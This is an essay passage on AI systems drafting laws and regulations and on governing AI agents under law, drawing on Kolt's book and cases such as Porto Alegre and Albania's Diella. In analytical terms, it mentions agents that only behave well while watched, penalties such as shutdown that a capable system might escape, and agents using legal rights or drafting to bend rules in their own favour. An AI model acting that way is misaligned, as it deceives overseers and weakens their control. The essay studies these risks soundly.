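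*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists several cases of governments using AI, or planning to use it, for legal work. In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had drafted. The United Arab Emirates has said it will use AI to draft national legislation, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to draft regulations. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions.

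In all these cases, a person or an elected body keeps the formal power to decide, but that power means little if they sign whatever the software produces. Porto Alegre's councillors passed the law before the colleague behind it told them that ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT's text became law there without the title, face or worldwide publicity that Diella had before it had any power over tenders. A more useful measure of an AI system's power than its title would be how often officials change or reject what it proposes, and whether they could still do the work without it.

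### AI agents and the law

Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, expects AI agents to take on three roles in the legal system. An agent that gathers market data from websites can break the law, so in practice the law applies to it, even if a court can't hold it responsible. An agent that buys data under a contract uses the law for its own task. An agent that drafts a regulation or a judgment helps make the law.

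The roles overlap, which creates a loop. Laws affect how companies build their agents, the agents help to write new laws, and those laws affect the next generation of agents. An agent could draft lenient rules for online payments that it then has to follow. Kolt sees an early version of this loop in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document that guides how its models behave. Several Claude models helped to write it at the company's invitation.

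Legislators also live under laws they have written, so the loop itself is not new. Kolt points out that companies have for centuries shaped the law to suit themselves, sometimes against the public interest. But AI agents could write rules faster than people can read them, or rules so intricate that only other agents can understand them. And if the same underlying model drafts a law and later interprets it, a drafting mistake may go unnoticed during interpretation, which is much how the agents on the crowded road failed.

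AI could also change law enforcement. Human police miss most minor offences, and Kolt thinks this gives people room to disobey unjust laws and campaign against them. AI agents that caught every offence would remove that room. But he admits that AI might also make law more consistent.

Kolt compares two ways researchers are trying to design AI agents that obey the law. The first relies on penalties, such as shutting down an agent that breaks the rules, but it is unclear whether they would deter an AI system or whether people could impose them on a very capable one. The second aims for agents that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, as most citizens do. That might stop an agent from looking for loopholes, though nobody knows how to tell such an agent from one that only behaves well while people are watching. Both approaches become circular once agents write much of the law they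 are supposed to obey.

Some scholars would give AI agents limited legal rights, such as the right to make contracts, because people and AI agents would then both benefit from trade. Kolt worries that agents with broad rights could use those rights to change the law further in their own favour. He still hopes that people and AI can develop the law together in a way that strengthens human freedom, but he admits there is no established way to do this.

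### When some of the parts can plan

In the earlier cases, all the planners were people, but an institution staffed by AI agents would have planners that are neither people nor fixed rules.

The institution would not necessarily have a plan. In the sepsis experiment, the same model protected patients better when it worked alone than when it worked in a team, until the researchers changed who was responsible for safety. How people organise the agents may therefore matter as much as each agent's goals. This fits List and Pettit's view that an organisation becomes an agent through its procedures.

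The main doubt about Sosa Valle's intelligent legal order is that the intelligence may belong to the judges and legislators. If AI agents did their work, the intelligence could no longer be theirs, but it might belong to the agents or to the companies that trained them. Researchers could test this by replacing every agent with a different company's model and checking whether the institution kept pursuing the same aim. If it did, even in situations that its written rules don't cover, the aim would be hard to attribute to any particular model.

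### The five questions

Nobody has shown that anything pushes human influence back down when something raises it. A fall in the share of decisions made by people would not by itself be evidence of steering. It would be better evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument if a country passed a law requiring human decisions and officials then began to approve whatever the software proposed, and did so faster where competition was stronger.

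AI agents can already draft new rules in the light of results. So far, people formally adopt the important ones.

Individual agents plan, but there is no good evidence that an institution made up of them has a plan of its own. In experiments so far, groups of agents have had trouble carrying out even a shared plan.

Resistance to change would probably come first from people whose income depends on AI, whom Jedlička calls AI loyalists. Companies that build AI already lobby against some regulation. An AI system that helped write its own rules could add to this resistance, but nothing in the government cases suggests that this has happened.

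People can still stop the AI systems that governments have announced. If Albania switched Diella off today, its tenders would go ahead because officials still know how to run them. A government that had let such officials go ten years earlier would have to find people who still knew how to evaluate bids before it could switch its system off.
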